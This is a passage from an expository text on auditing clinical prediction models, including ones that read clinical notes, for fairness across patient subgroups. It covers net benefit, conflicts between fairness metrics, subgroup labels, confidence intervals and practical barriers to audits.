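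Equal flag rates are the only measure in the table that ignores outcomes. Even a perfect model fails this test if one group is sicker, so it is a poor general test. It is useful when the recorded outcome is itself biased, because every other measure depends on that outcome being correct. *Critical appraisal* recommends a conditional version when there are legitimate reasons for risk to differ, such as other illnesses. Comparing Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions would probably have exposed the bias in the cost algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied.

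### Net benefit

None of the six measures weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Net benefit does, and it takes the relative weight from the threshold. Since a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each true case, a false positive there costs a ninth of what a true positive gains. For a threshold t, the weight is t/(1 − t):

Net benefit = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

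In the worked example of 1,000 discharges, 100 patients were readmitted and the model flagged 200, 70 of them correctly. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts for a ninth of a readmission found, so net benefit is 70 − 130/9, or about 56 per 1,000. A model that found 56 readmissions and raised no false alarms would have the same net benefit. Flagging everyone would score 100 − 900/9, or zero, the same as flagging nobody. If the same 200 flags had come from a threshold of 25%, each false alarm would count for a third of a readmission found, and net benefit would drop to 27. At 35%, the model's PPV, it would be zero. Flagging does more good than harm only when the share of flagged patients who have the outcome exceeds the threshold.

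Among the 100 patients in that example who speak little English, the model flagged three of the ten who were readmitted. If it also flagged 12 who were not readmitted, the group's net benefit at the 10% threshold is 17 per 1,000 patients, against 60 for everyone else, so both groups gain from the model but patients who speak little English gain less.

That comparison works because the two groups have the same base rate. When base rates differ, net benefit can mislead. If a hospital flags nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although the policy hurts more people in a group where the outcome is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore put the base rate p back into the formula:

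Subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if none of its members would have the bad outcome, and 0 if all of them would and none receives treatment.

The team tried this on a model of five-year diabetes risk in 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large research database. People with a predicted risk above 15% would join a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases. Without any programme, the White group scored 9,801 per 10,000 and the Asian group 9,380. A model that included ethnicity raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap from 421 to 373. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and cut that group's gain from 55 points to 23. Enrolling a random 5% of people left both groups worse off but narrowed the gap by 25 points, so an audit that looked only at the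 gap would have counted it as an improvement.

### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, no imperfect model can score equally on sensitivity, false-positive rate and PPV at once. The reason is arithmetic. In a group of N patients with base rate p, the model finds sensitivity × p × N true positives. By the definition of PPV, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N patients without the outcome gives:

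False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose sensitivity is 80% and PPV is 50% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, 200 patients have the outcome. The model correctly flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 160 of the 800 patients without the outcome, a false-positive rate of 20%. In group B, 100 patients have the outcome. The model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 900, a rate of 8.9%. If the hospital instead held the false-positive rate at 20% in both groups, PPV in group B would fall.

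| | Group A (base rate 20%) | Group B (10%), same PPV | Group B (10%), same false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.9% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 32% | 16% | 26% |

Chouldechova published the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The company replied that defendants with high scores reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both statements were true. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so a score with equal PPV had to have unequal error rates.

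Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

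*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives the example of a test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate, used in two groups with base rates of 20% and 30%. Half of the flagged patients in the first group have the outcome, compared with 63% in the second. Among unflagged patients, about 6% and 10% have it. A "low-risk" result is therefore less reassuring to a clinician when the patient is in the second group. For results to mean the same thing in both groups, the false-positive rate in the second would have to rise to about 39%.

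The conflict is small when the groups' base rates are close. If both groups have a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 20%, base rates of 11% and 12% imply false-positive rates of 39.6% and 43.6%, a gap of 4 points. An auditor who finds a gap of 15 points between such groups has to look for another cause. This calculation assumes that the recorded base rates are right, but label bias can distort those too.

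### Gaps that need no defect in the model

Like unequal base rates, differences in case mix can produce a gap between groups even when the model is fair. Case mix is how a group's patients are spread between low and high risk. In the invented example below, every prediction is exactly right, the base rates are equal, and the threshold is 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and true risks | 500 patients at 2%, 500 at 38% | 500 patients at 15%, 500 at 25% |
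| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 62.5% |
| False-positive rate | 39% | 47% |
| PPV | 38% | 25% |

Group B does worse on every measure of accuracy because its patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A hospital might see this pattern if group B were mostly frail older people and group A were a mix of frail and healthy people. The pattern is consistent with Kleinberg's theorem, because equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee that a useful model will.

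An auditor can check for this by calculating the AUC that a group's predictions would produce if all of them were correct, which is 0.58 for group B. If the observed AUC matches, the gap comes from how closely the predictions are bunched together. A second possible cause of bunching is that the clinical notes leave out facts that separate sicker patients from healthier ones, which pushes predictions toward the middle even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Adding information from outside the notes, such as laboratory results, helps to distinguish the two causes. If group B's predictions then spread out and stay accurate, the notes had left out relevant facts.

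Real audits often do not settle whether a model is fair. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict death in a US intensive care unit from admission notes, vital signs and demographic details. Its AUC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The gap was much wider, 0.62 against 0.45, on the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines PPV and sensitivity across thresholds. But this score depends heavily on the base rate, because random guessing scores about the base rate itself. Among Black patients, 9% died, compared with 13% of all patients. The model scored about five times as high as guessing would for Black patients and 4.7 times as high for patients overall, whose score was 0.61. So the wider gap seems to come mostly from the difference in base rates. The base rate does not explain the AUC gap, and the team's statistical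 test found that the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients.

### The dispute over which measure to use

Some researchers favor calibration in every group and a threshold that reflects the harms of the decision. A patient deciding whether to accept a treatment needs the predicted risk to be accurate for people like them. If the predictions are calibrated and the threshold is sensible, each patient gets the better choice on average, given the information the model uses, and the remaining gaps in error rates come from differences in risk. Paulus and Kent take this view of decisions in which patient and clinician want the same thing.

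Calibration has to hold within each group, because a model that is calibrated overall can still do harm in every group. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) describes such a model for 50 men and 50 women. It predicts a risk of either 80% or 20%, the threshold is 50%, and it is harmful in both sexes. This could happen if, for example, the model predicts 80% for 40 men, of whom 38 have the outcome, and for ten women, of whom two do. Then 40 of those 50 patients have the outcome, or 80%, as predicted. Among the patients given a 20% risk, eight of the ten men and two of the 40 women have the outcome, which is ten out of 50, or 20%. The men would do better if the hospital treated all of them, and the women would do better if it treated none.

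Anderson's team found evidence that error rates can be the wrong measure of fairness. They studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates whether a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection and so needs a catheter to collect urine. After its developers replaced race with two other predictors, the duration of the fever and any past infection, the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others fell from 44 percentage points to 14. Among 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and seven no longer did, while among 180 other children, eight newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Yet expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499, and the difference in utility between the groups did not change significantly.

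This result is weaker than it sounds. The utilities are billing costs: $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit, about $24 for the catheter and $4 for antibiotics. A missed infection counts as a second visit and a course of antibiotics, so the calculation leaves out the pain of a catheter and the kidney damage that can follow a late diagnosis. The difference between the groups also shrank by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, and a test set of 292 children may have been too small to confirm the reduction. A gap in predictions is still different from a gap in outcomes, but the UTICalc result doesn't show that closing the gap in predictions was pointless.

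Advocates of equal error rates reasonably object that a useless model can be calibrated. A model that gave every patient in a group the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but if that average were below the threshold for flagging patients, the model would miss everyone in the group who had the outcome. Requiring equal sensitivity rules this out if the model detects any patients with the outcome in another group. It also matches a common intuition that two patients who will both deteriorate should have the same chance of being flagged.

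Enforcing equal sensitivity causes problems. In the case-mix example, raising group B's sensitivity from 62.5% to 95% would mean flagging about 433 more patients whose true risk is 15%, which is below the level at which the hospital thinks it worth acting. Group B's net benefit would fall from 31 per 1,000 to about 4. The hospital could instead equalize sensitivity by missing more patients in group A, which helps no one. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of levelling down is common in practice.

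They prefer to focus on the worst-off group and raise its subgroup net benefit as far as possible. When a hospital can act on every flag, no group has to lose out, because the hospital can use whichever model and threshold serve each group best. Limited capacity forces a choice between groups, although the loss may be small. In the team's lung-cancer example, a health service could scan only 3% of people. Choosing thresholds to favor the most deprived fifth of the population, instead of the whole population, raised that fifth's net benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the whole population's by 0.8. *Critical appraisal* reports a related proposal to accept that performance varies between groups and require a minimum for each.

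Both versions depend on numbers that the data can't supply, so someone has to choose the minimum, or the threshold and treatment effect assumed in calculating subgroup net benefit. Even if the model performs well, a group can be worst off because the disease is common in it, so the result reflects health inequality as much as the model. The method also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate.

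A fourth position is that the argument over metrics misses much of the harm. A 2026 editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* warns that bias goes well beyond fairness metrics and urges hospitals to address biased training data and the settings in which they use the tools, according to GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026). Chouldechova made a similar point about criminal justice, where a score that is fair by some criteria can still have unequal effects depending on how courts use it. A readmission model could flag patients with equal sensitivity in every language group but lead to phone calls that only English speakers can follow, and no measure in the table would detect that.

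This is a reason to measure more than the model, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two models. Roller and colleagues add that a model with known weaknesses in some groups may still help where clinicians have no other support, provided its documentation reports performance for each group. They also warn against treating such disclosure as a substitute for improving the model.

Calibration within groups is the strongest candidate for a minimum requirement, because a miscalibrated score misleads its users whatever decision they are making. Calibration alone is not enough, as the group-average model shows. The next measure to check depends on what the hospital does when the model flags a patient.

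### Matching the measure to the decision

Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions by whether patients benefit from getting a particular score. Someone deciding whether to take a statin wants an accurate estimate, whether it is high or low. A patient competing for one of a limited number of nurse visits is better off with a high score. Paulus and Kent call predictions used in the second kind of decision "polar" and argue that only these raise questions of fairness between groups, as distinct from accuracy.

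For a scarce service such as home visits after discharge, missing a high-risk patient is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a nurse's time, but a missed patient goes home without help and often belongs to the group the service is meant to reach. Roy and colleagues therefore prioritize equal false-negative rates across groups, which is the same as equal sensitivity. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, the protocol for a tool that would direct behavioral support to children with diabetes, also prioritizes equal false-negative rates. If the rates of two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers will adjust the thresholds before using the tool.

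Ranking also matters because the service goes to the patients who score highest. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* gives this as the reason that developers judge such tools by AUC. But the usual AUC gap compares patients only with others in their own group, while patients from different groups compete for the same places. Suppose a model understates every risk in one group by a quarter. Its AUC within that group is unchanged, yet a patient there with a true risk of 20% scores 15% and loses the place to a patient from another group who is correctly scored at 16%. Checking calibration within each group would reveal this error, as would a cross-group AUC, which is the chance that a patient with the outcome in one group outscores a patient without it in the other.

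Sepsis alerts need a modified test of equal sensitivity, so Roy and colleagues compare missed cases across groups at a fixed alarm rate. A missed case can be fatal, and they cite a study in which each hour's delay in treating septic shock cut survival by about 7.6%. But staff who get too many alarms start to ignore them, so without a fixed rate, a model could raise its sensitivity for one group through alarms that nobody answers.

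False positives matter more than false negatives when a model's predictions prompt end-of-life conversations. Some intensive care units use a predicted risk of death to decide when to talk with a family about the goals of treatment. A patient whom the model misses may die without anyone having asked what they wanted. A false positive can lead to a premature conversation and pressure to limit treatment for someone who would have lived. If the hospital sets the threshold at a predicted risk of 80%, it counts each false positive as heavily as four true positives. Roy and colleagues point out that the intensity of treatment at the end of life already differs by race, so a higher false-positive rate in one group would add to an existing disparity.

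When a model's predictions prompt end-of-life conversations, the first measures to check are positive predictive value (PPV) and calibration among the highest scores. An average over all patients can hide problems with both. For example, say the model gives 100 patients in each of two groups a risk of about 85%. In one group 85 die, and in the other 65 die, so 35 families in the second group have that conversation about a patient who survives. If each group has 5,000 patients and the other predictions are accurate, the second group's average calibration error is only 0.4 percentage points, while its largest error in any bin is 20 points.

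Even good calibration at the highest predicted risks is not enough for this decision. Paulus and Kent describe a model trained on records from many hospitals, some of which treat dying patients less aggressively or give poorer care. The model learns higher death rates for the kinds of patients those hospitals see, and its predictions can then become self-fulfilling, as in the radiotherapy example.

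Groups of patients may also differ in how they weigh the two errors. Some families would much rather have the conversation too early than too late, and others prefer the reverse. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) warns that a single net-benefit curve for the whole population can give the wrong answer in that situation. An auditor could instead ask patients in each group what threshold they would choose, then calculate the group's net benefit at that threshold.

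Hospitals often use one score for several purposes. Intensive care teams may consult the same predicted risk of death when they assign beds and when they plan conversations with families. Patients lose out in bed assignment if the model understates their risk, but in planning conversations if it overstates their risk. A model that understates risk in one group could therefore fail an audit for bed assignment and look cautious in one for family conversations, so the hospital needs a separate audit for each use.

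## How is a subgroup audit of a text-based model carried out?

A subgroup audit compares a model's results across groups of patients. Calculating the measures is quick, and most of the work is deciding what to compare and checking whether the hospital's records can support the comparison.

A team at Stanford's academic medical center audited two models that predict death within a year and estimated how long each task took. One was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, which sells electronic health record software. The index uses 46 items, such as age, laboratory results and diagnoses. The other was Stanford's own model, which uses about 13,000 items, including orders for tests and procedures. Doctors wanted the scores to help them choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment someone would want near the end of life. Neither model processes notes, so the audit illustrates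 only the steps that all subgroup audits share.

### Decisions to make before seeing any results

The audit plan first specifies the decision the model will inform, the patients it will cover, when it will score them, and the threshold. Results for one use may not hold for another. In primary care, the Stanford team tested the Epic index at a threshold of 15%, and it flagged 9% of patients, including 37% of those whom doctors thought might die. On the cancer wards, at a threshold of 45%, it flagged 21% of patients, including 27% of those whom doctors thought might die. For a text-based model, the plan also has to list the notes that exist when the model scores a patient, because a discharge summary written later can reveal the outcome.

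Next, the auditors choose the groups. In *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023), STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, asks developers to identify in advance the groups that the technology might serve badly or harm. Developers can find these groups by reviewing published evidence, consulting clinicians and people with relevant experience, and analyzing the data. They should then report results for each group and say which groups the data represent poorly. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, report that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the project's 29 recommendations, which they intend as prompts for inquiry instead of a checklist.

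In *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 24 studies that tested the fairness of text-based clinical tools. Most of the studies compared patients by gender and race or ethnicity, and fewer by age. The review points out that people with disabilities, people with mental illness and patients admitted at weekends receive little attention. Because the model processes notes, there is also reason to include patients with conditions that attract stigmatizing language, such as sickle cell disease and addiction.

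Testing combinations of characteristics can reveal problems that are hidden when each characteristic is tested separately. On the precision-recall score described earlier, the mortality model that Roller and colleagues tested reached 0.57 for women and 0.45 for Black patients, but only 0.36 for Black women. A lower death rate among Black women may explain part of that drop, but separate results for race and sex would not have shown the drop at all.

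Combining attributes also quickly increases the number of groups. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, most of them small. An auditor who tests 12 groups on four measures each, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm per test, should expect two or three apparent gaps even if the model is equally good for everyone. It therefore helps to name a few groups and measures as the main test and label everything else exploratory. STANDING Together also asks for a search beyond the chosen groups, and any gap found that way needs confirmation in new data.

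The plan should also set the limits at which a group passes or fails, because people find it easier to excuse a gap once they have seen it. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, the 30-day mortality study mentioned earlier, flagged a group if its AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall AUC or its calibration gap exceeded 2 percentage points. It flagged five groups, but it did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and its fixed limits did not account for group size. If 10% of patients die, a perfectly calibrated model would breach a 2-point limit by chance in about one audit in 20 for a group of 900 patients, and in about one in three for a group of 200.

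A limit also needs a consequence, such as the change of thresholds planned for the diabetes tool.

### Who is in each group?

Before comparing groups, the auditors need to know who recorded each patient's race, sex and language, and how. Column names can be misleading. The team at Stanford learned from the database's documentation that a field called "gender_source_value" held the patient's sex. Most of the studies in Anadria's review did not report where their race or gender labels came from.

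STANDING Together asks people who compile a dataset to state how many patients have "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" in each field, and to explain why if they can. Those patients belong in the audit as a separate group. If auditors drop them, the results describe only people with complete records. Alderman and colleagues give the example of datasets that exclude people whose gender is neither male nor female.

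Some teams have to estimate the characteristic that defines the subgroups because their data do not include it. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* describes a cancer registry that does not record ethnicity. Its researchers used software that guesses ethnicity from a person's name, and ran the fairness test only on the 11,576 records for which the software gave an answer. They call this a starting point with many caveats. Wrong guesses, like errors in recorded race, usually make a real gap between groups look smaller, so a small gap in such an audit is weak evidence of fairness.

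Auditors can check the group labels in the record by asking a sample of patients in each group how they describe themselves and comparing their answers with the labels. For language, auditors need to know both the preferred language on file and whether an interpreter was present. Some patients with a language other than English on file speak English well, and some who need an interpreter do not get one.

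### Is the recorded outcome right?

Errors in the label carry over into the audit, so someone has to check the label against patients' charts. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* compared a classifier that identifies opioid misuse from hospital notes with a screening in which patients answered questions about their drug use. This classifier is diagnostic, not prognostic. The two methods disagreed on 1,091 patients, of whom 1,081 were positive by the classifier and negative by the screening. A reviewer who read the charts found that misuse was at least probable in 533 of these 1,081 patients (49.3%), so nearly half of the classifier's apparent false positives were probably errors in the label.

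The reviewer read only the cases in dispute, so the review could not find patients whom both the classifier and the screening had missed. To find them, reviewers also need to read a random sample of charts with no recorded outcome from each group. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 100 recorded cases. Reviewers read 100 of the other 900 charts in each group and find two unrecorded cases in group A and eight in group B. Scaled to all 900 charts, that makes 18 unrecorded cases in group A and 72 in group B, so the records capture about 85% of cases in group A and 58% in group B. These samples are too small to be sure that the groups differ, because the 95% intervals for the two rates of unrecorded cases (about 0–7% and 4–15%) overlap. With 300 charts per group and the same rates, the difference would be clear.

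Charts often omit readmissions to other hospitals, so checking a readmission label may require insurance claims. Charts may also be less complete for one group than for another.

Reviewers should not see the model's output while they judge patients' outcomes. A Stanford team could not wait a year to learn who died, so it asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care), and it counted patients as having the outcome if the doctor answered "no". The doctors could not see the Epic score, but they could see the flag from Stanford's own model, and one of them sometimes consulted it for patients with rarer cancers. That gives Stanford's model an unfair advantage in the comparison with Epic's.

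The surprise question is also an imprecise proxy for death. In earlier studies, between 15% and 79% of patients who got a "no" went on to die. On the cancer wards, doctors answered "no" three times as often as the Epic index predicted a death. Some of the patients who got a "no" will have survived the year, so the index may have been closer to the actual death rate than the doctors were, even though the gap looks like severe miscalibration.

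Labels that depend on quick human judgment deserve the most suspicion. Roller's team also tested a model that uses German ambulance records to sort patients by urgency. A manual check found that about 30% of the triage labels were wrong.

### Calculating the results

Once the auditors have settled the groups and labels, they calculate the chosen measures for each group, each with a 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate the interval. A computer draws patients at random from the group, with replacement, until it has a sample of the original size, then recalculates the measure. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The computer should draw patients rather than notes or hospital stays, because several notes about one person are not independent.

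The bootstrap fails in very small groups. When a Stanford subgroup had only one relevant patient, the interval had zero width, which suggests perfect certainty. The team recommends using exact methods for such groups and reporting every result as a fraction, such as "2 of 22" instead of "9%", so that readers can see how small the numbers are.

Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, audited an opioid misuse classifier on data from 1,000 patients in one health system and 53,974 in another. They compared false-negative rates across four racial and ethnic groups, with bootstrapped intervals. The classifier missed 32% of Black patients who misused opioids and 17% of White patients who did.

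They then found that the Black patients the classifier missed had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the White patients it missed, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients it identified. A false-negative rate counts every missed patient equally, so it would not have shown that the classifier was missing some of the sickest. Comparing how sick the missed patients were takes little extra work, because the auditor already has a list of them.

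An audit that reports only one type of error can miss a disparity in another. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* reports similar false-negative and false-positive rates for Black and White patients. But 29% of the Black patients the tool flagged did not misuse any substance, compared with 22% of the flagged White patients, and the intervals (26–34% and 18–26%) barely overlap. If staff respond to a flag by questioning the patient about drug use, a larger share of flagged Black patients will face those questions without cause.

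The auditor finishes the calculation by drawing a calibration plot for each group, which compares predicted and observed risk in each bin. The Stanford team used five bins. These plots are noisy for small groups. In a bin of 50 patients with a true risk of 10%, the observed rate will often fall anywhere between 2% and 18%. The auditor should look for a consistent pattern across bins, such as a curve that stays above the diagonal, and should pay most attention to the bins around the threshold, where an error changes what happens to the patient.

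### Checks that a text-based model needs

A table of results by race and sex may show a gap but not its source. With a text-based model, the auditor can also break the results down by features of the notes.

| Feature | What a gap may point to |
|---|---|
| Note length | Too little information, or a long note that the model cuts off |
| Author's role | Wording or detail that varies between nurses, trainees, senior doctors and social workers |
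| Type of note | A model trained mostly on one type, such as discharge summaries |
| Clinic or ward | Local templates and abbreviations |
| Interpreter use | Less detailed histories |
| No note yet | Patients whom the model cannot score |

Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, plan to audit a tool that finds problems such as falls and delirium in Scottish hospital records. They plan to compare note length and documentation density across groups, then test whether differences in accuracy persist after accounting for note length and how common each problem is.

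Suppose a model identifies 80% of patients with the outcome when their notes are long and 50% when their notes are short. In group A, 80% of these patients have long notes, and in group B 40% do. Sensitivity is then 74% in group A and 62% in group B, although the model does equally well in both groups at any given note length. The hospital can infer from this breakdown that longer notes or extra data would probably help more than adjusting the model for race. The gap is still a problem, because the model misses a larger share of group B's patients with the outcome.

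Long notes can cause problems too, because some models, including NYUTron, cut off text past a length limit. An auditor would want to know what share of each group's notes exceeds the limit and what the missing part usually contains.

A test set built from notes leaves out patients who have none, which can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups are readmitted, and five in group A and 20 in group B had no note when the model ran. If the model identifies 75% of the readmitted patients with notes in each group, an audit of only those patients shows no gap. Among all 100 readmitted patients in each group, however, it identifies about 71 in group A and 60 in group B. A missing item within a note can also matter. Roller's triage model identified 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but 67% when the record did not give the patient's age.

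Two features of the test data can make a text-based model look better than it is. Clinicians copy so much text between notes that a model may recognize a patient it saw in training, so each patient's notes must all be in either the training data or the test data. Guellil's team could not guarantee this because they had no way to tell which of their 2,040 discharge summaries, from 200 patients, belonged to the same person. Auditors also often work with copies from which software has removed names and other identifying details, and Anadria and colleagues cite evidence that such software does not work equally well for all groups. The model will process the original notes in use, so auditors should test it on at least a sample of those.

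The audit can end with a small set of counterfactual tests on perhaps 100 notes, chosen so that many of the predicted risks are close to the threshold. For each note, the auditor prepares a paraphrase as a baseline, a version with a different stated race, one that mentions an interpreter, two that describe missed doses in neutral and loaded terms, and one with a changed laboratory value. The auditor records the average shift in predicted risk, its direction, and the number of patients who cross the threshold. If paraphrasing moves scores by half a point in either direction and the loaded term "noncompliant" raises nearly all of them by two points, the word has a systematic effect. With 100 notes, the tests will miss subtle effects. They are most useful for explaining a gap that the comparison with outcomes has already found.

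### When a group is too small

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients had the outcome, not on how many patients the group contains. For an observed sensitivity s among n patients with the outcome, the approximate 95% interval is:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If 40 patients in a subgroup had the outcome and the model's sensitivity for them is 75%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 88%. With 400 such patients, it runs from about 71% to 79%, about a third as wide.

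The auditor then calculates an interval for the gap between the two groups, which is more reliable than checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap. Comparing this interval with a limit set in advance leads to one of three verdicts. For example, the limit might be 10 percentage points, and the comparison group might have a sensitivity of 80%, measured on 2,000 patients with the outcome.

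| Patients with the outcome | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Gap in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% (62–88%) | 5 (−9 to 19) | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 75% (71–79%) | 5 (0.4 to 9.6) | Pass |
| 40 | 50% (35–65%) | 30 (14 to 46) | Fail |

The group of 400 passes even though the gap is probably real, because the whole interval lies within the limit. The small group in the last row still fails clearly because its gap is so large. An auditor who tested only for statistical significance would have passed the first group and failed the second, even though both have the same observed sensitivity and there is much better evidence that the second group's gap is tolerable.

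Reaching 400 patients with the outcome can take a long time. At a readmission rate of 11%, a group needs about 3,600 discharges to reach that number. If the group accounts for 3% of discharges, a hospital would need about 121,000 in total. NYU Langone had 29,286 in the first four months of 2022, so it would need nearly a year and a half. Reliably detecting a gap between 75% and 65% takes about 330 patients with the outcome in each group.

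The Stanford team calculated in advance how many patients it needed to measure overall calibration accurately: 176 in primary care, 66 in general hospital medicine and 19 on the cancer wards, where the outcome was common. Samples this small include very few patients from the smaller groups, and the team drew no conclusions from results based on fewer than ten patients.

The team's clearest finding shows how hard it is to judge a small group. On the cancer wards, doctors thought that 22 patients recorded as Hispanic or Latino, with race "Other", might die within a year. The Epic index flagged two of them, and none of the 13 men. It flagged 27% of all the cancer-ward patients who doctors thought might die within a year, and the team judged the difference significant. However, the index flagged about 26 of the other 83 patients. By an exact test, if it were equally likely to flag patients in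 either group, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The result is also less certain because the team tested many groups and some patients were in the data more than once.

The calibration results show the same pattern, however. In this group, doctors answered "no" 6.9 times as often as the index predicted a death, compared with three times as often overall. The team thinks the index underestimated these patients' risk but acknowledges that the doctors may have overestimated it. Settling this would require data on which patients later died.

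When one hospital has too few patients in a group, the obvious remedy is to pool data from several hospitals. This works if the hospitals use the same model version, threshold and outcome definition, but a pooled figure can conceal poor performance at one hospital. Suppose a model finds 34 of 40 readmitted patients from a group at one hospital and 22 of 40 at another. The pooled sensitivity is 70%, with an interval of 60% to 80%, although the hospitals' own results are 85% and 55%. Each hospital should therefore see its own result next to the pooled one, which describes neither hospital accurately if their results differ by more than chance would explain.

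Some checks don't need outcome data. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, match patients from different groups who have similar age, weight, illnesses and type of surgery, and measure how much the model's predictions for them differ. Only 166 of the 59,047 surgical patients in their data were Native American. The team held back a fifth of all patients for testing, which would include about 33 Native American patients. If 10% of them had the outcome, that would be about three patients, too few to estimate sensitivity. But 33 patients may be enough to show that the model scores the group differently from similar patients in other groups. Because similarity is judged from the record, the matched patients will not be equally ill if clinicians recorded fewer of one group's illnesses.

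An auditor can also read the chart of every patient the model missed. Reading 20 charts takes a few hours and may show that most of these patients had very short notes or came from one clinic.

If the result is still inconclusive, the report should say so and give the fraction. "No significant difference" is misleading because most readers will take it to mean that the model works equally well. The next step depends on how much harm an error would cause. If a flag leads to an extra phone call and everyone keeps their usual care, it may be reasonable to use the model while collecting more data. If a flag could lead doctors to limit treatment, the hospital should not rely on the model for that group until it has enough evidence. But withholding the model also harms those patients if it would have helped them, so the hospital should set a date to review the decision.

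### Why so few models get an audit

Audits like these are uncommon. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 papers published between 2019 and 2024. Five (2.5%) raised the question of fairness between groups, and 43 reported any demographic information about the people in their data. Two-thirds of the papers used posts from social media or online forums, which seldom come with such information. Only ten used health records, and none described a rigorous test in a realistic clinical setting.

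Research on addiction has a similar gap. In *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders*, Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang (2026) note that few studies test these models separately on Black or American Indian and Alaska Native patients, although both groups have high rates of death from overdose. Another review, *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, also describes fairness evaluations as uncommon. Both papers cite the 2021 opioid audit as evidence of what such a test can find, which suggests that few newer examples exist.

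Labor is part of the explanation, though a smaller part than it may seem. The Stanford audit took 115 person-hours, including 48 for processing and analyzing the data, 24 for asking doctors for their judgments, and 24 for an incentive scheme that rewarded doctors with chocolates. The doctors spent only nine hours answering the questions. The team estimates that a repeat would take about 75 hours, because much of the time went into writing code and drafting presentations for the first time. An audit of a text-based model would take longer, since reading 300 charts in each of two groups, at ten minutes a chart, adds 100 hours.

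Delays were a bigger obstacle. The Stanford audits took eight to ten months, mostly because people had other work and the team had to wait for replies and data. Only some employees could extract Epic's scores, and several IT departments had to coordinate to produce lists of patients. When the team linked the doctors' answers to the scores and demographic records, it lost about a quarter of the answers for the Epic index and 45% for Stanford's own model. If the lost patients differed from the rest, the results are biased in a way the audit cannot measure.

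The team then surveyed ten people who would decide whether to use the models. All ten said that subgroup results would affect their decision. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data. Most of the ten had also worked on the audit, so they were probably more favorable to audits than other clinicians would be.

Privacy rules can stop an audit. Guellil's team worked with summaries from NHS Lothian, the health service for the Edinburgh area, inside a secure research environment. The organizations that control the data did not let the team link the summaries to patient identifiers because they were concerned that patients could be re-identified. Without that link, the researchers did not know any patient's age, sex, ethnicity or need for an interpreter, so they could not compare the tool's accuracy between groups or test whether clinicians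 documented some groups differently.

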